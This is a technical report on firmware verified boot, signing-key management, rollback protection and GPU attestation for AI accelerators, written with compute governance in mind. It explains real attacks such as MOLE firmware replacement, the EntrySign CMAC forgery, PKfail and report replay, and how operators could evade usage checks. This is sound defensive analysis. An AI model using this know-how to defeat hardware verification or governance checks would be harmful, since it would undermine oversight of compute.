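AMD advertises verified boot for its Instinct GPUs but does not explain how it works. Its brochure for the MI350 series lists secure boot, secure update and recovery, and a cryptographic identity that lets each GPU prove it is genuine. AMD (2026) mentions secure boot in its announcement of the newer MI400 series, along with encrypted links between GPUs. Neither document states which part of the chip starts first, where the trusted key is stored, or whether the driver supplies some of the firmware. A buyer could reasonably believe that these GPUs reject unsigned firmware, but would have to ask AMD how they do so.

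Google describes its servers in more detail than its TPUs. The Titan chip checks the signature and security version number of a machine's boot firmware, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025). In its account of boot integrity, Google Cloud explains that each machine has a sealed credential, which the operating system can use only if the measurements from start-up match Google's policy. A server with unexpected firmware may still start, but it cannot prove its identity to Google's other systems.

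It is less clear how far this reaches into the TPU. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company extended its hardware security architecture to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. It describes attestation that rests on Titan and runs from the first changeable code up to the operating system. That appears to describe the server that hosts the TPUs, and Google does not set out the TPU's own start-up sequence. Google also checks the attestation results internally, using its own authentication service and reference values. It plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence, but only for Private AI Compute, which answers users' requests and does not train models.

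Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its Trainium chips for training AI models and puts them in servers that use Nitro, its system of custom cards and chips for running servers. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* identifies the Nitro Controller as the root of trust for the whole server. The controller manages the firmware that goes onto the other components, and an encrypted drive attached directly to it holds the firmware for the whole system. The description suggests that this includes Trainium's firmware. If so, a customer who rents the server would find it hard to tamper with the stored copy.

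AWS does not appear to have published whether Trainium checks its own firmware. Its other statements are about who can access customers' data, and they do not explain what a chip does when its firmware has a bad signature. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company's assurance that no Amazon employee has a way to access the data that customers send to an accelerator, including Trainium. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) extends the same promise to AI accelerators in general.

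Microsoft discloses the least. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) covers the memory, arithmetic units and networking of Microsoft's newest AI chip at length, but on firmware it mentions only that Azure's management system rolls out updates across the fleet. ServeTheHome reported from a 2024 presentation that the earlier Maia 100 has "confidential compute capabilities". These normally depend on verified firmware, so the chip probably has some form of verified boot. Microsoft has published an overview of Azure's hardware security, including a BMC with a built-in root of trust, but does not connect any of it to Maia.

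The lack of published detail doesn't show that these chips skip firmware checks. Google, AWS and Microsoft design them mainly for their own data centres, so they have less reason to publish the details than a company that sells chips to others. For compute governance, the more serious problem is that the chip's designer is also its operator. An inspector might rely on NVIDIA's signature to stop a cloud company from altering a GPU's firmware. With a TPU, the inspector would be checking Google, which can presumably sign new firmware itself, and even flawless verified boot would accept whatever Google signed.

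### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Caliptra would replace some of these private designs with one that anyone can examine. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. The published design includes the circuits, ROM and firmware, and CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use it without modification. Major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of a committee of the four founders.

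What Caliptra does depends on which of two modes the chipmaker chooses. In the simpler one, called passive mode, it mainly keeps records:

1. When the power comes on, Caliptra's ROM and the main chip's ROM start together.
2. The main chip waits until Caliptra is ready, then fetches its first piece of changeable firmware.
3. Before running that firmware, the main chip measures it and deposits the measurement with Caliptra.
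4. Each later stage authenticates and measures the next one, and deposits that measurement before handing over control.
5. Caliptra later signs the measurements for anyone who asks what the chip has started.

In this mode, Caliptra authenticates only its own firmware, and the rest of the chip has to authenticate everything else. If a chipmaker left those checks out, unsigned firmware would run and Caliptra would only record it. The record covers configuration as well as code, including whether debugging features that expose the chip's internal state are enabled.

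The record also has to be complete. Until Caliptra's own firmware is running, its ROM can store only eight measurements. If the chip sends more than eight, it has to switch attestation off until the next full restart, so that nobody mistakes a partial record for a complete one.

A more basic weakness is that Caliptra relies on the chip to send accurate measurements. CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated measurements as a threat but gives no countermeasure in that entry. In practice, the chip's own ROM has to provide the protection by measuring the first piece of firmware correctly before that firmware can interfere.

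In the second mode, called subsystem mode, Caliptra also controls which firmware may run. It authenticates its own firmware, then a manifest for the chip's other firmware, and then the firmware of a control processor that the chipmaker programs. The control processor fetches everything else and requests authorisation from Caliptra for each item. This is much closer to what a government would want from an accelerator, because a published design controls whether firmware runs. Subsystem mode does not settle whose signatures Caliptra accepts. Both the chip's vendor and its owner sign Caliptra's own firmware, so the owner has some control over which versions of it run.

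Version 2.1, released in October 2025, changed less about start-up than its publicity suggests. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, compares it with version 1.0 and presents the complete security subsystem as an advance. According to CHIPS Alliance's roadmap, most of that subsystem belonged to version 2.0, due in April 2025, including verified boot for the vendor's firmware, the control processor, a way to load firmware through a recovery interface, and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Version 2.1 added a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on secret keys, extra protection for Caliptra's processor, and a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives, which matters more to drive makers than to accelerator makers.

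Caliptra's size should not be an obstacle. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports that the full subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, nearly a third of them in the circuit that handles quantum-resistant cryptography. A modern AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors or more, so Caliptra would take up a tiny part of it.

It is much harder to establish which chips use Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no products. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) comes closest to naming them. It describes Caliptra as helping to build trust in the firmware on processors, GPUs and TPUs, but does not identify a model or generation. The newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote in an early article that it understood Google and Microsoft were aiming to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after,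 but plans for chips often slip.

No public document appears to confirm that any particular shipping accelerator contains Caliptra. AMD's MI350 uses DICE, a standard way for a chip to derive its identity from a built-in secret and the firmware it starts. Caliptra also uses DICE, but so do other designs, so this does not show that the MI350 contains Caliptra. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but the accounts of Hopper and Blackwell describe NVIDIA's own FSP as the root of trust. An inspector who wanted to rely on Caliptra would have to ask each manufacturer which chips include it, and which version and mode they use.

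### Mali, a GPU that accepted unverified firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers, have a microcontroller that schedules the GPU's work and manages its memory. As on Hopper, the driver supplies the microcontroller's firmware when it initialises the GPU. Unlike Hopper, some Mali systems ran this firmware without verifying its signature.

In 2025 Lu and colleagues exploited this gap in an attack called MOLE. According to the summary in *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), an attacker who already controlled the operating system's kernel could replace the microcontroller's firmware with a malicious version. The malicious firmware could copy data out of the GPU's protected memory at more than 40 megabytes per second. It could also change an AI model's output, for instance by making it misclassify an image, while the GPU seemed to work normally.

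The attack defeated security systems that researchers had designed to withstand a hostile operating system. Those systems controlled which software could reach the protected memory, but they trusted the microcontroller, which needed access to do its job. The same mistake would make a usage counter on an AI accelerator worthless, because anyone who could replace the firmware that produces the count could falsify it, however well the chip protected the stored value.

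Hasan's proposed remedy, FAARM, moves the check to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the device's main processor. The driver still fetches the firmware but has to pass it to the monitor with a signed manifest. The monitor hashes the firmware, verifies the manufacturer's signature and checks that the version is newer than the last one it accepted. It then writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory against further changes.

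In Hasan's tests, checking the hash and signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average and locking the memory took another 0.22, for a total of 1.56. Hasan says a typical GPU takes more than 100 milliseconds to initialise, so the check and lock would add less than 2 per cent. FAARM also blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 attempts to load outdated firmware.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because Hasan tested FAARM in an emulation on Google Colab, a service for running code in the cloud, rather than on a Mali GPU. Ordinary files stood in for the secure storage. The timings measure how fast Google's servers can verify a signature, and a phone's processor could be slower. The perfect blocking rate mainly confirms that the program follows its own rules. The central point is probably still right, because verifying one signature at start-up takes little time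 on nearly any modern processor.

Under Hasan's rule as written, the monitor rejects any firmware version that is not newer than the last one it accepted. But the driver supplies the firmware every time it initialises the GPU, so the monitor would accept a version at the first start and reject the same version at the second. The rule should reject only older versions.

A hostile driver might also be able to change the firmware after the monitor hashes it but before the monitor writes it into protected memory, unless the monitor first makes a private copy. NVIDIA's FSP avoids this problem by copying the first mutable code before checking it.

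FAARM would be a sound defence against a remote intruder if these details were corrected, but Hasan assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the device and cannot compromise the secure monitor. The operator of a training cluster already has physical access, and may be able to compromise the monitor too.

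## Signing keys, old versions and who may approve firmware

Verified boot shows only that someone with the right private key signed the firmware, not that the code is sound or that the signer was authorized to use the key. An inspector who relies on it is therefore trusting whoever holds the key, including to guard it well.

### The maker's approval and the owner's

Firmware is authentic if it comes from the device's maker, and authorised if the device's owner has agreed to run it. A GPU firmware release with a known flaw is still authentic, but a careful cloud company would stop authorising it.

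Devices differ in which kind of approval they check. The Open Compute Project's design for ownership transfer covers only authorisation, so the device installs and runs only what its owner has signed, and the maker's signature is out of scope. The project's secure boot specification also allows dual signing, in which a device requires both the owner's and the maker's signatures and neither party can override the other.

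| Signature the device requires | What a dishonest operator can run | What a dishonest maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's | Any version the maker has signed, unless the device blocks old ones | Sign a version with a back door, which the device will accept |
| The owner's | Anything | Offer a bad version, which runs only if the owner signs it |
| Both | Any version the maker has signed, unless the device blocks old ones | Offer a bad version, which runs only if the owner signs it |

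Dual signing would suit an inspector about as well as the maker's signature alone, because the operator still cannot alter the firmware without the maker's help. Dual signing also gives the operator some protection against the maker. The drawback for an inspector is that the operator can withhold its signature from an update, including one that fixes a usage counter.

The specification also forbids makers from keeping master unlock keys or back-door keys. Chinese regulators have raised fears about such keys in NVIDIA's chips. If ownership of a device with dual signing changes, the customer's keys should become primary and the maker's secondary.

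OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, has a procedure for transferring ownership. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner first unlocks the chip. The new owner then creates three kinds of key: one to verify firmware at start-up, one to unlock ownership later, and one to endorse the next owner. The new owner sends the public halves to the previous owner, who signs and packages them for the chip. The chip's maker doesn't need to take part and cannot interfere.

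This stops a thief from taking over a stolen chip, since the previous owner would not endorse the thief's keys. It can't reliably trace exported chips from buyer to buyer, because an operator who secretly sells a cluster can hand over the private keys with the hardware, leaving no transfer for the chips to record.

### From creating a key to retiring it

The Open Compute Project requires signers to generate keys from properly tested sources of randomness to keep attackers from guessing them. The private key should stay in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes signatures without revealing the key.

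The specification recommends two levels of key, because the more often people use a key, the more chances they have to lose it. The root key, whose hash is in the device's fuses, signs only a short list of keys called a key manifest. The keys on that list sign the firmware. The maker can keep the module that holds the root key disconnected from any network, while the computers that build firmware use a second module, which holds the firmware-signing keys, every week. If one of the firmware-signing keys leaks, the maker signs a new manifest without it.

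The device also has to stop accepting the old manifest, which still has a valid signature. In the specification's example, each manifest has a number, which the ROM compares with a count in the fuses after checking the signature. If the number is one higher than the count and the manifest is marked for revocation, the ROM burns another fuse and rejects the older manifest from then on. One byte of fuses is enough to revoke eight keys or manifests.

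The specification recommends activating the new key first, then updating the backup and recovery images, and only then revoking the old key. If a maker revokes a key while the device's recovery image still depends on it, the next failure could leave the device with no firmware it can start. The specification also forbids revoking the last valid key, because the device would then accept no firmware at all. The device must therefore keep accepting that key even if it is stolen.

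Computer makers that use Intel's Boot Guard cannot replace a fused key after a leak. A ransomware group stole private keys from the computer maker MSI in 2023, and in 2025 Boot Guard keys from another manufacturer, Clevo, turned up in a firmware update package. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explain in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that devices stay vulnerable years after such a leak because the hash in the hardware cannot change, and that one company's leaked keys can turn up in another company's products.

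### Blocking old versions

To retire a bad release, makers normally use security version numbers rather than changing keys, which can also invalidate good releases. Each release has a number, and the device stores the lowest one it will accept. Gupta (2025), in *The evolving landscape of secure boot and device attestation*, describes the usual arrangement, which keeps this minimum in fuses so that nobody can lower it.

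Suppose release 1.0 of a GPU's firmware has a flaw that lets software reset a usage counter. Release 1.1 fixes the flaw, and release 1.2 only adds a feature. The maker raises the security version for release 1.1 but not for 1.2.

| Release | Security version | If the fuses read 1 | If the fuses read 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (flawed) | 1 | Runs | Blocked |
| 1.1 (fixed) | 2 | Runs, and the fuses move to 2 | Runs |
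| 1.2 (new feature) | 2 | Runs, and the fuses move to 2 | Runs |

Once the GPU has started 1.1 or 1.2, it will never run 1.0 again, even though the signature on 1.0 is still valid. The operator can switch between 1.1 and 1.2, which is useful if the new feature causes trouble. But if 1.1 crashes, the operator can't return to 1.0, so a sensible maker tests the new image in a spare area of flash before burning the fuse.

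The Open Compute Project requires devices to block old firmware versions and notes that each separately updated component may need its own version counter. A server with dozens of kinds of firmware may therefore need dozens of counters, and a gap in any one leaves that component exposed to flaws in its old versions.

Rollback protection has a large gap when the operator is the adversary. An operator who never installs 1.1 never blows the fuses that would block the flawed release, and can keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts. Fuses cannot solve this, so the inspector has to use attestation to learn which version is running and then insist on an update. The Open Compute Project's notes on common threats similarly recommend that honest operators detect the defective version from its measurement and then start an update.

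### The theft of NVIDIA's certificates

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. It threatened to publish what it had stolen unless NVIDIA removed the cryptocurrency mining limits from its RTX 30 graphics cards. The material it leaked included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign drivers and programs for Windows, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security and attack PCs*.

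The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, as TechPowerUp reported, yet Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. Criminals soon used the certificates to disguise malware, including a program that gives an attacker remote control of a PC. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* expected Microsoft to add them to its list of revoked certificates. Until then, administrators could write their own rules to block them.

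These certificates were for Windows software, and the press reports do not suggest that the thieves obtained a key for GPU firmware. A stolen firmware key would be far more serious, because NVIDIA signs the firmware for every GPU of a generation and an attacker could use the key on all of them. It would also be harder to revoke. Windows can download a new list of bad certificates, but a GPU starting from its ROM has only the data in its fuses and the firmware it receives. It usually has no trustworthy clock either, so an expiry date would offer little protection.

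The thieves' ransom demand was that NVIDIA lift a restriction on what owners could do with their own GPUs. Breaking compute governance limits on AI chips would be worth much more, so those limits would give more capable attackers a reason to go after the signing keys.

### PKfail

Most servers use UEFI secure boot to decide which bootloaders and operating systems may start. The Platform Key is the top-level key, and its holder can change the lists of approved and forbidden software. American Megatrends International (AMI), which sells boot firmware to computer makers, supplied a test version of this key with its sample code and expected customers to replace it. Many didn't, even though the test certificates were labelled "DO NOT TRUST".

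The private half of one of these keys then leaked. It was in a public GitHub repository from January to June 2023, in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone who guessed the password could approve malicious software for every machine that used the key.

*PKfail*, by Binarly, the security firm that found the problem, reports untrusted keys in more than 10 per cent of the firmware images it scanned. The affected images came from almost 900 device models and were released between May 2012 and June 2024. Matrosov and Pagani, both of Binarly, put the collection at 80,000 images and found 22 different test keys in it. Makers of the affected devices included Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, which all sell AI servers. Owners later uploaded 13,125 images to Binarly's free checking service, and 1,380 had an untrusted key, close to the original rate.

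Owners can repair an affected device by installing a new Platform Key. Binarly adds that they must also assume the device is compromised and check its lists of approved and forbidden software. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no new firmware with the problem that year.

PKfail was repairable because the Platform Key is in rewritable storage. If an accelerator maker burned a test key into fuses and left no room for another, it would have to replace the chips. Anyone could read the "DO NOT TRUST" label during the twelve years it was there, which suggests that few buyers look at the keys in their machines. The Open Compute Project recommends including the verification keys in a device's measurements. A verifier could then recognise a test key without opening the server.

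### EntrySign

EntrySign was a flaw in how AMD's processors checked signatures on microcode, the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. Google's researchers found that, without stealing a key, they could make the processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed.

A signature is only as safe as the hash function behind it. For that function AMD used CMAC, which two parties with a shared secret key normally use to authenticate messages. It is not safe as a hash function once an attacker knows the key. CMAC works through a message in blocks. At each block *m* it combines the block with the previous result *s* and encrypts the outcome:

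new result = Encrypt(*s* ⊕ *m*)

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who alters the earlier blocks changes the previous result from *s* to *t*. The attacker can compute *t* and replace the next block, *m*, with *t* ⊕ *s* ⊕ *m*. When the function combines this block with *t*, the two copies of *t* cancel out, so it encrypts *s* ⊕ *m* exactly as before. If the remaining blocks are unchanged, the final hash is too.

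All the processors that checked the same patches needed the same key, so extracting it from one would have exposed the others. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers' account that the key was an example already published in NIST's document on CMAC, and that AMD had reused it from the first Zen generation to at least the fourth. With the key, the researchers could forge microcode patches, as well as public keys with the same hash as AMD's real one.

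Google reported the EntrySign flaw to AMD in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. The flaw became public in February 2025, 131 days after Google's report. AMD's bulletin covers EPYC server processors from the 7001 to the 9005 series, though AMD added the Zen 5 generation only in April 2025. Exploiting EntrySign requires administrator rights on the machine, which are hard for an outsider to get but which an operator already has.

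The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It works because AMD's separate security processor can update the checking routine before the main processor cores load any microcode. Installing the fix requires a BIOS update from the machine's maker. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update alone is not enough, and that machines without the BIOS update cannot get microcode newer than the October 2025 release. Customers who rent a protected virtual machine can check for the fix through attestation on processors that support it.

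If an accelerator had the same mistake in its first ROM, there might be no earlier boot stage to correct it. The maker would have to redesign the chip, and chips already sold would keep accepting forged firmware. Outside review of the signature-checking code before manufacture is therefore worth more than almost any later measure.

### Public logs and open code

None of the measures described so far would expose a maker who secretly signed a special version for one customer. A government might demand such a version for spying, or a friendly maker might supply one that undercounts usage. The signature would be genuine, and nobody else would know the version existed.

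A public signing log is a list that anyone can read and that allows no deletions, to which the maker adds the hash of every image it signs. The log arranges these hashes in a tree, combining each pair into a new hash and repeating this until one remains at the top. To prove that an image is on a list of a million entries, the maker supplies only about 20 hashes. A device or verifier can then refuse any image without such a proof. Outsiders also have to compare the top hashes they receive, or the log's operator could show different lists to different people.

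A public log shows which firmware images exist but not what they do. If the maker publishes the source code, outsiders can read it, but they still need to know that the signed image was built from it. If the build is reproducible, anyone can check this by compiling the same code with the same tools, which produces an identical file with the same hash. An inspector could then compare the hash built from the reviewed code with those in the public log and a GPU's attestation.

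Caliptra comes closest to this for accelerators, because its circuit designs and firmware are public. NVIDIA keeps the source of its GPU firmware private, so a log would be the more realistic first step for its chips. The log would reveal little about the code, but an inspector could at least learn from it how many versions are in circulation.

### Signatures for the age of quantum computers

Most firmware signatures, including those on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, use RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could forge either kind. An update can switch ordinary software to new algorithms, but not a chip whose ROM can verify only RSA signatures, so the chip's designers have to choose its signature algorithms years ahead.

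The replacements fall into two families. One, which includes LMS and XMSS, relies only on hash functions. In the simplest version, the signer picks two secret numbers and publishes their hashes, then reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can check the revealed number by hashing it, but a forger would have to work backwards from a hash to the secret number. LMS and XMSS sign whole messages more compactly than signing each bit this way, and they place many one-time keys under a single public key.

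Each one-time key can safely sign only one message, because signing a second, different message reveals information that helps a forger. An LMS key with a ten-level tree gives 1,024 signatures, enough for nearly twenty years of weekly releases, so tracking which one-time keys have been used matters more than the limit. If the signer is restored from last month's backup, it might reuse keys it has used since then. Poschmann's *Q Safe Secure Boot* lists the ban on backing up LMS keys among the practical difficulties. If the only signing module fails, the maker can no longer sign firmware for chips already in the field, so it should put more than one public key in each chip.

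ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, has no such limit and is easier to manage. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Caliptra supports both LMS and ML-DSA. According to Thales, version 1 has an option to require LMS, and version 2 added ML-DSA. Design & Reuse's *Breaking Ground in Post-Quantum Cryptography Real World Implementation Security Research* (2025) reports that researchers attacked Caliptra's ML-DSA circuit in January 2025 by measuring its power consumption. Such an attack threatens the secret keys a chip uses to sign its attestations, but it would not help anyone forge firmware, because checking a firmware signature involves no secret. Version 2.1 added countermeasures, according to CHIPS Alliance.

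US deadlines apply to government systems, though chipmakers sell much the same products to everyone. An executive order of June 2026 requires quantum-resistant signatures on designated high-value federal systems by the end of 2031. A memo the same month set a 2035 deadline for the rest, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports. National security systems follow a stricter list of algorithms from the National Security Agency (NSA), with a deadline of 1 January 2027. On 2 December the NSA told operators of these systems to speed up, singling out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because they may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The next day NIST promised to phase out quantum-vulnerable algorithms sooner but gave no new dates,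 as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes.

### What AI found in 2026

AI systems produced several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, but none breaks a signature algorithm that protects firmware today. In July Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, which was a candidate for a future NIST signature standard and which no production system used. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

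The November results bear more directly on firmware. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. For a fixed number of lattice components, its running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA fixes *n* at 256 and gains strength by adding components, and the algorithm is useless at that size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Older attacks need less computation but are also far from feasible.

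The group, a panel of independent cryptographers, expects improvements to the attack soon but cannot tell whether they will matter at practical sizes. Anthropic wrote that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-DSA uses, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a 23 November paper also used AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient.

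The lattice attack does not work against hash-based signatures, so LMS or XMSS is the safer choice for a root key that has to last as long as the chip. ML-DSA is reasonable for the everyday keys in a manifest, provided the chip can also verify signatures from another algorithm if ML-DSA is broken. The review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A chip that required both an LMS and an ML-DSA signature would stay safe as long as either scheme remained unbroken, but it would take somewhat longer to start and need a larger ROM.

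## How a chip proves to others what it booted

When an accelerator checks its firmware, the result stays inside the chip. An inspector, or a customer renting the chip from a cloud company, needs evidence of that result and may not trust the operator's account. In attestation, the chip provides this evidence by signing its measurements with a key that the operator should be unable to read. NVIDIA's H100 is the best example because outside researchers have captured its attestation reports and certificates.

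### One exchange with an H100

The verifier is a program, which may run on the server that will use the GPU or somewhere else entirely. Putting together the account by Gu and colleagues and one on NVIDIA's developer forum, the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the GPU with a request for a report.
2. It collects a chain of five certificates. In each certificate, one party vouches with its signature for a public key. The GPU supplies the two certificates for its own keys, and the driver supplies the three that lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
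3. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy and checks the signatures in the chain. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware (VBIOS).
5. The verifier checks the report's signature and nonce.
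6. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and compares them with the measurements.

*EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a system for running AI on protected hardware, notes that the order of the steps can vary. The verifier uses its own root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a chain of false certificates beneath it.

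Each of the 64 records contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. According to an answer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, the measurements also cover the GPU's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. They therefore cover the resource manager, which an inspector would not find on the GPU's flash chip.

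| What someone tries | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Passing off a counterfeit GPU, or software that imitates one | The certificate chain, because the fake has no private key that NVIDIA has certified |
| Using a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has withdrawn | The revocation check |
| Editing a genuine report | The signature on the report |
| Sending a genuine report from last week | The nonce |
| Running firmware that NVIDIA never released | The comparison with reference values |
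| Running an old, genuine release with a known flaw | Nothing, unless the verifier sets a minimum version |
| Having a genuine GPU in another machine answer | Nothing |

The nonce works because the GPU's signature covers it. Suppose an operator saves a good report, installs different firmware, and sends the saved report to the next inspector. The saved report contains the old nonce, and if the operator replaces it with the new one, the signature no longer matches.

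Old firmware passes verification because the verifier looks up the reference values for the version listed in the report. An H100 running a flawed release will match NVIDIA's file for that release, at least while NVIDIA still offers the file. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists version numbers and the comparison result as separate verifier outputs, so an inspector can use the version numbers to enforce a minimum version.

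A failed check does not necessarily mean cheating. If the nonces don't match, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to try again, perhaps with a different driver version, and to report the problem if it continues. That is sensible for an honest customer, but an inspector would want to record every failure, because an operator trying to replay old reports would produce the same error.

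### A signing key that depends on the firmware

When it makes an H100, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for the public half. The GPU does not sign its reports with this key. It uses a separate attestation key, which it derives by combining a fused secret with measurements of some of its firmware:

attestation key = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

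The Device Identity Key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links each report back to NVIDIA.

Under DICE, the standard that AMD's MI350 uses, a chip derives a key from its fused secret and the hash of the firmware it starts. Suppose the hash begins 2cf24dba and the chip derives key A. If someone changes one bit of the firmware, so that the hash begins 185f8db3, the same chip derives key B, which has no visible relation to key A. Someone who knows key A cannot work out key B or the fused secret.

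Verified boot should already stop altered firmware from running on an H100, so deriving the key this way is most useful when NVIDIA replaces one genuine release with another. For example, if a flaw in release 1.0 let an attacker steal a permanent attestation key, the attacker could forge reports for the life of the GPU. With DICE, the GPU derives a new key when it starts release 1.1, and the attacker cannot calculate it. The verifier must still reject the old key, and the GPU must block rollback to release 1.0, which would restore the old key.

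DICE gives no protection if an attacker extracts the fused secret, because every later key is derived from it. It also covers only the firmware used in that derivation. A change elsewhere in the GPU doesn't alter the attestation key, so the verifier has to find the change in the 64 records.

Outsiders are not sure which part of the GPU signs the report. Gu and colleagues, working largely from patents, say the SEC2 security processor signs it. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, an NVIDIA engineer instead describes a separate attestation partition on the GPU System Processor (GSP). If the engineer is right, the signing code shares a processor with the large resource manager, and the key's security depends partly on how well NVIDIA has separated the two.

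### What SPDM carries

The GPU and the driver exchange these messages using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. SPDM defines how one device requests another's certificates and signed measurements. It does not specify what the measurements should be or whose certificates to trust, so a verifier that uses SPDM with both an NVIDIA and an AMD GPU still needs separate certificates and reference values for each.

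SPDM can also set up an encrypted connection. On the H100, the driver and the GSP use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if others can read everything they send. They derive 44 keys from that secret to protect different kinds of traffic between the server and the GPU.

On boards with an external root of trust, that chip answers SPDM requests too. The forum engineer explains that the chip attests itself and the contents of the GPU's flash memory "out-of-band", meaning without going through the driver. An inspector could use this to cross-check what the driver passes along. The cross-check would not cover the first mutable code or the resource manager, which come from the server's disk.

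### The driver and the virtual machine

The user who started the forum thread on "driver" measurements had modified NVIDIA's driver and loaded it, and the GPU's attestation still passed. It passed because the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver sends to the GPU, not the driver itself. The driver runs on the server's main processor, where the GPU cannot measure it.

The evidence about the driver has to come from the main processor, which can provide it through confidential computing. A processor with this feature runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, encrypting the machine's memory and keeping the server's own operating system out. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both can sign a report of what the virtual machine contained when it started, which can include the driver. NVIDIA's GPUs extend the protection by encrypting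 the data they exchange with the virtual machine and blocking outside access to most of their memory.

A complete check therefore needs reports from both the processor and the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service verifies them together before the customer sends any secrets, such as the key to an encrypted AI model.

Confidential computing protects a tenant from the company that runs the server. In a training cluster, the company that owns the servers often also trains the model, so it controls the virtual machine as well. An inspector could then learn from the processor's report which software the company chose to start. The report would be useful only if the inspector had approved that software beforehand, including whatever part of it records usage. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney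 and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A government that hoped to read usage from those counters would need NVIDIA to change this.

### Several GPUs at once

At first, NVIDIA's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, which is far too few for training a large model. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe, a mode for Hopper that assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The GPUs encrypt the data they exchange with the main processor, but not the data they exchange with one another.

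Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic too, in groups of up to eight. The procedure for a single GPU has not changed, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. A server can also divide its GPUs among several confidential tenants, in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Serialized Bridge* by running two tenants with two GPUs each on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Each tenant could see only its own pair.

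Yin and Wang also found a gap in the evidence. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, which sets up the connections, runs on the host, outside the tenant's virtual machine. The tenant can verify each GPU and see that the connections are working, but cannot verify the Fabric Manager or the switches' routing tables, which determine where the GPUs' traffic can go. They suggest signing the routing tables and moving the Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can be attested.

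Encryption also slows training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential mode made well-configured models 1 to 3 per cent slower at answering users, but made training on eight B200 GPUs 10 to 13 per cent slower. Nearly all of the training slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. If the figure held for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the operator would lose the equivalent of at least 1,000 of them, which would be a strong reason to oppose a rule requiring confidential mode for training.

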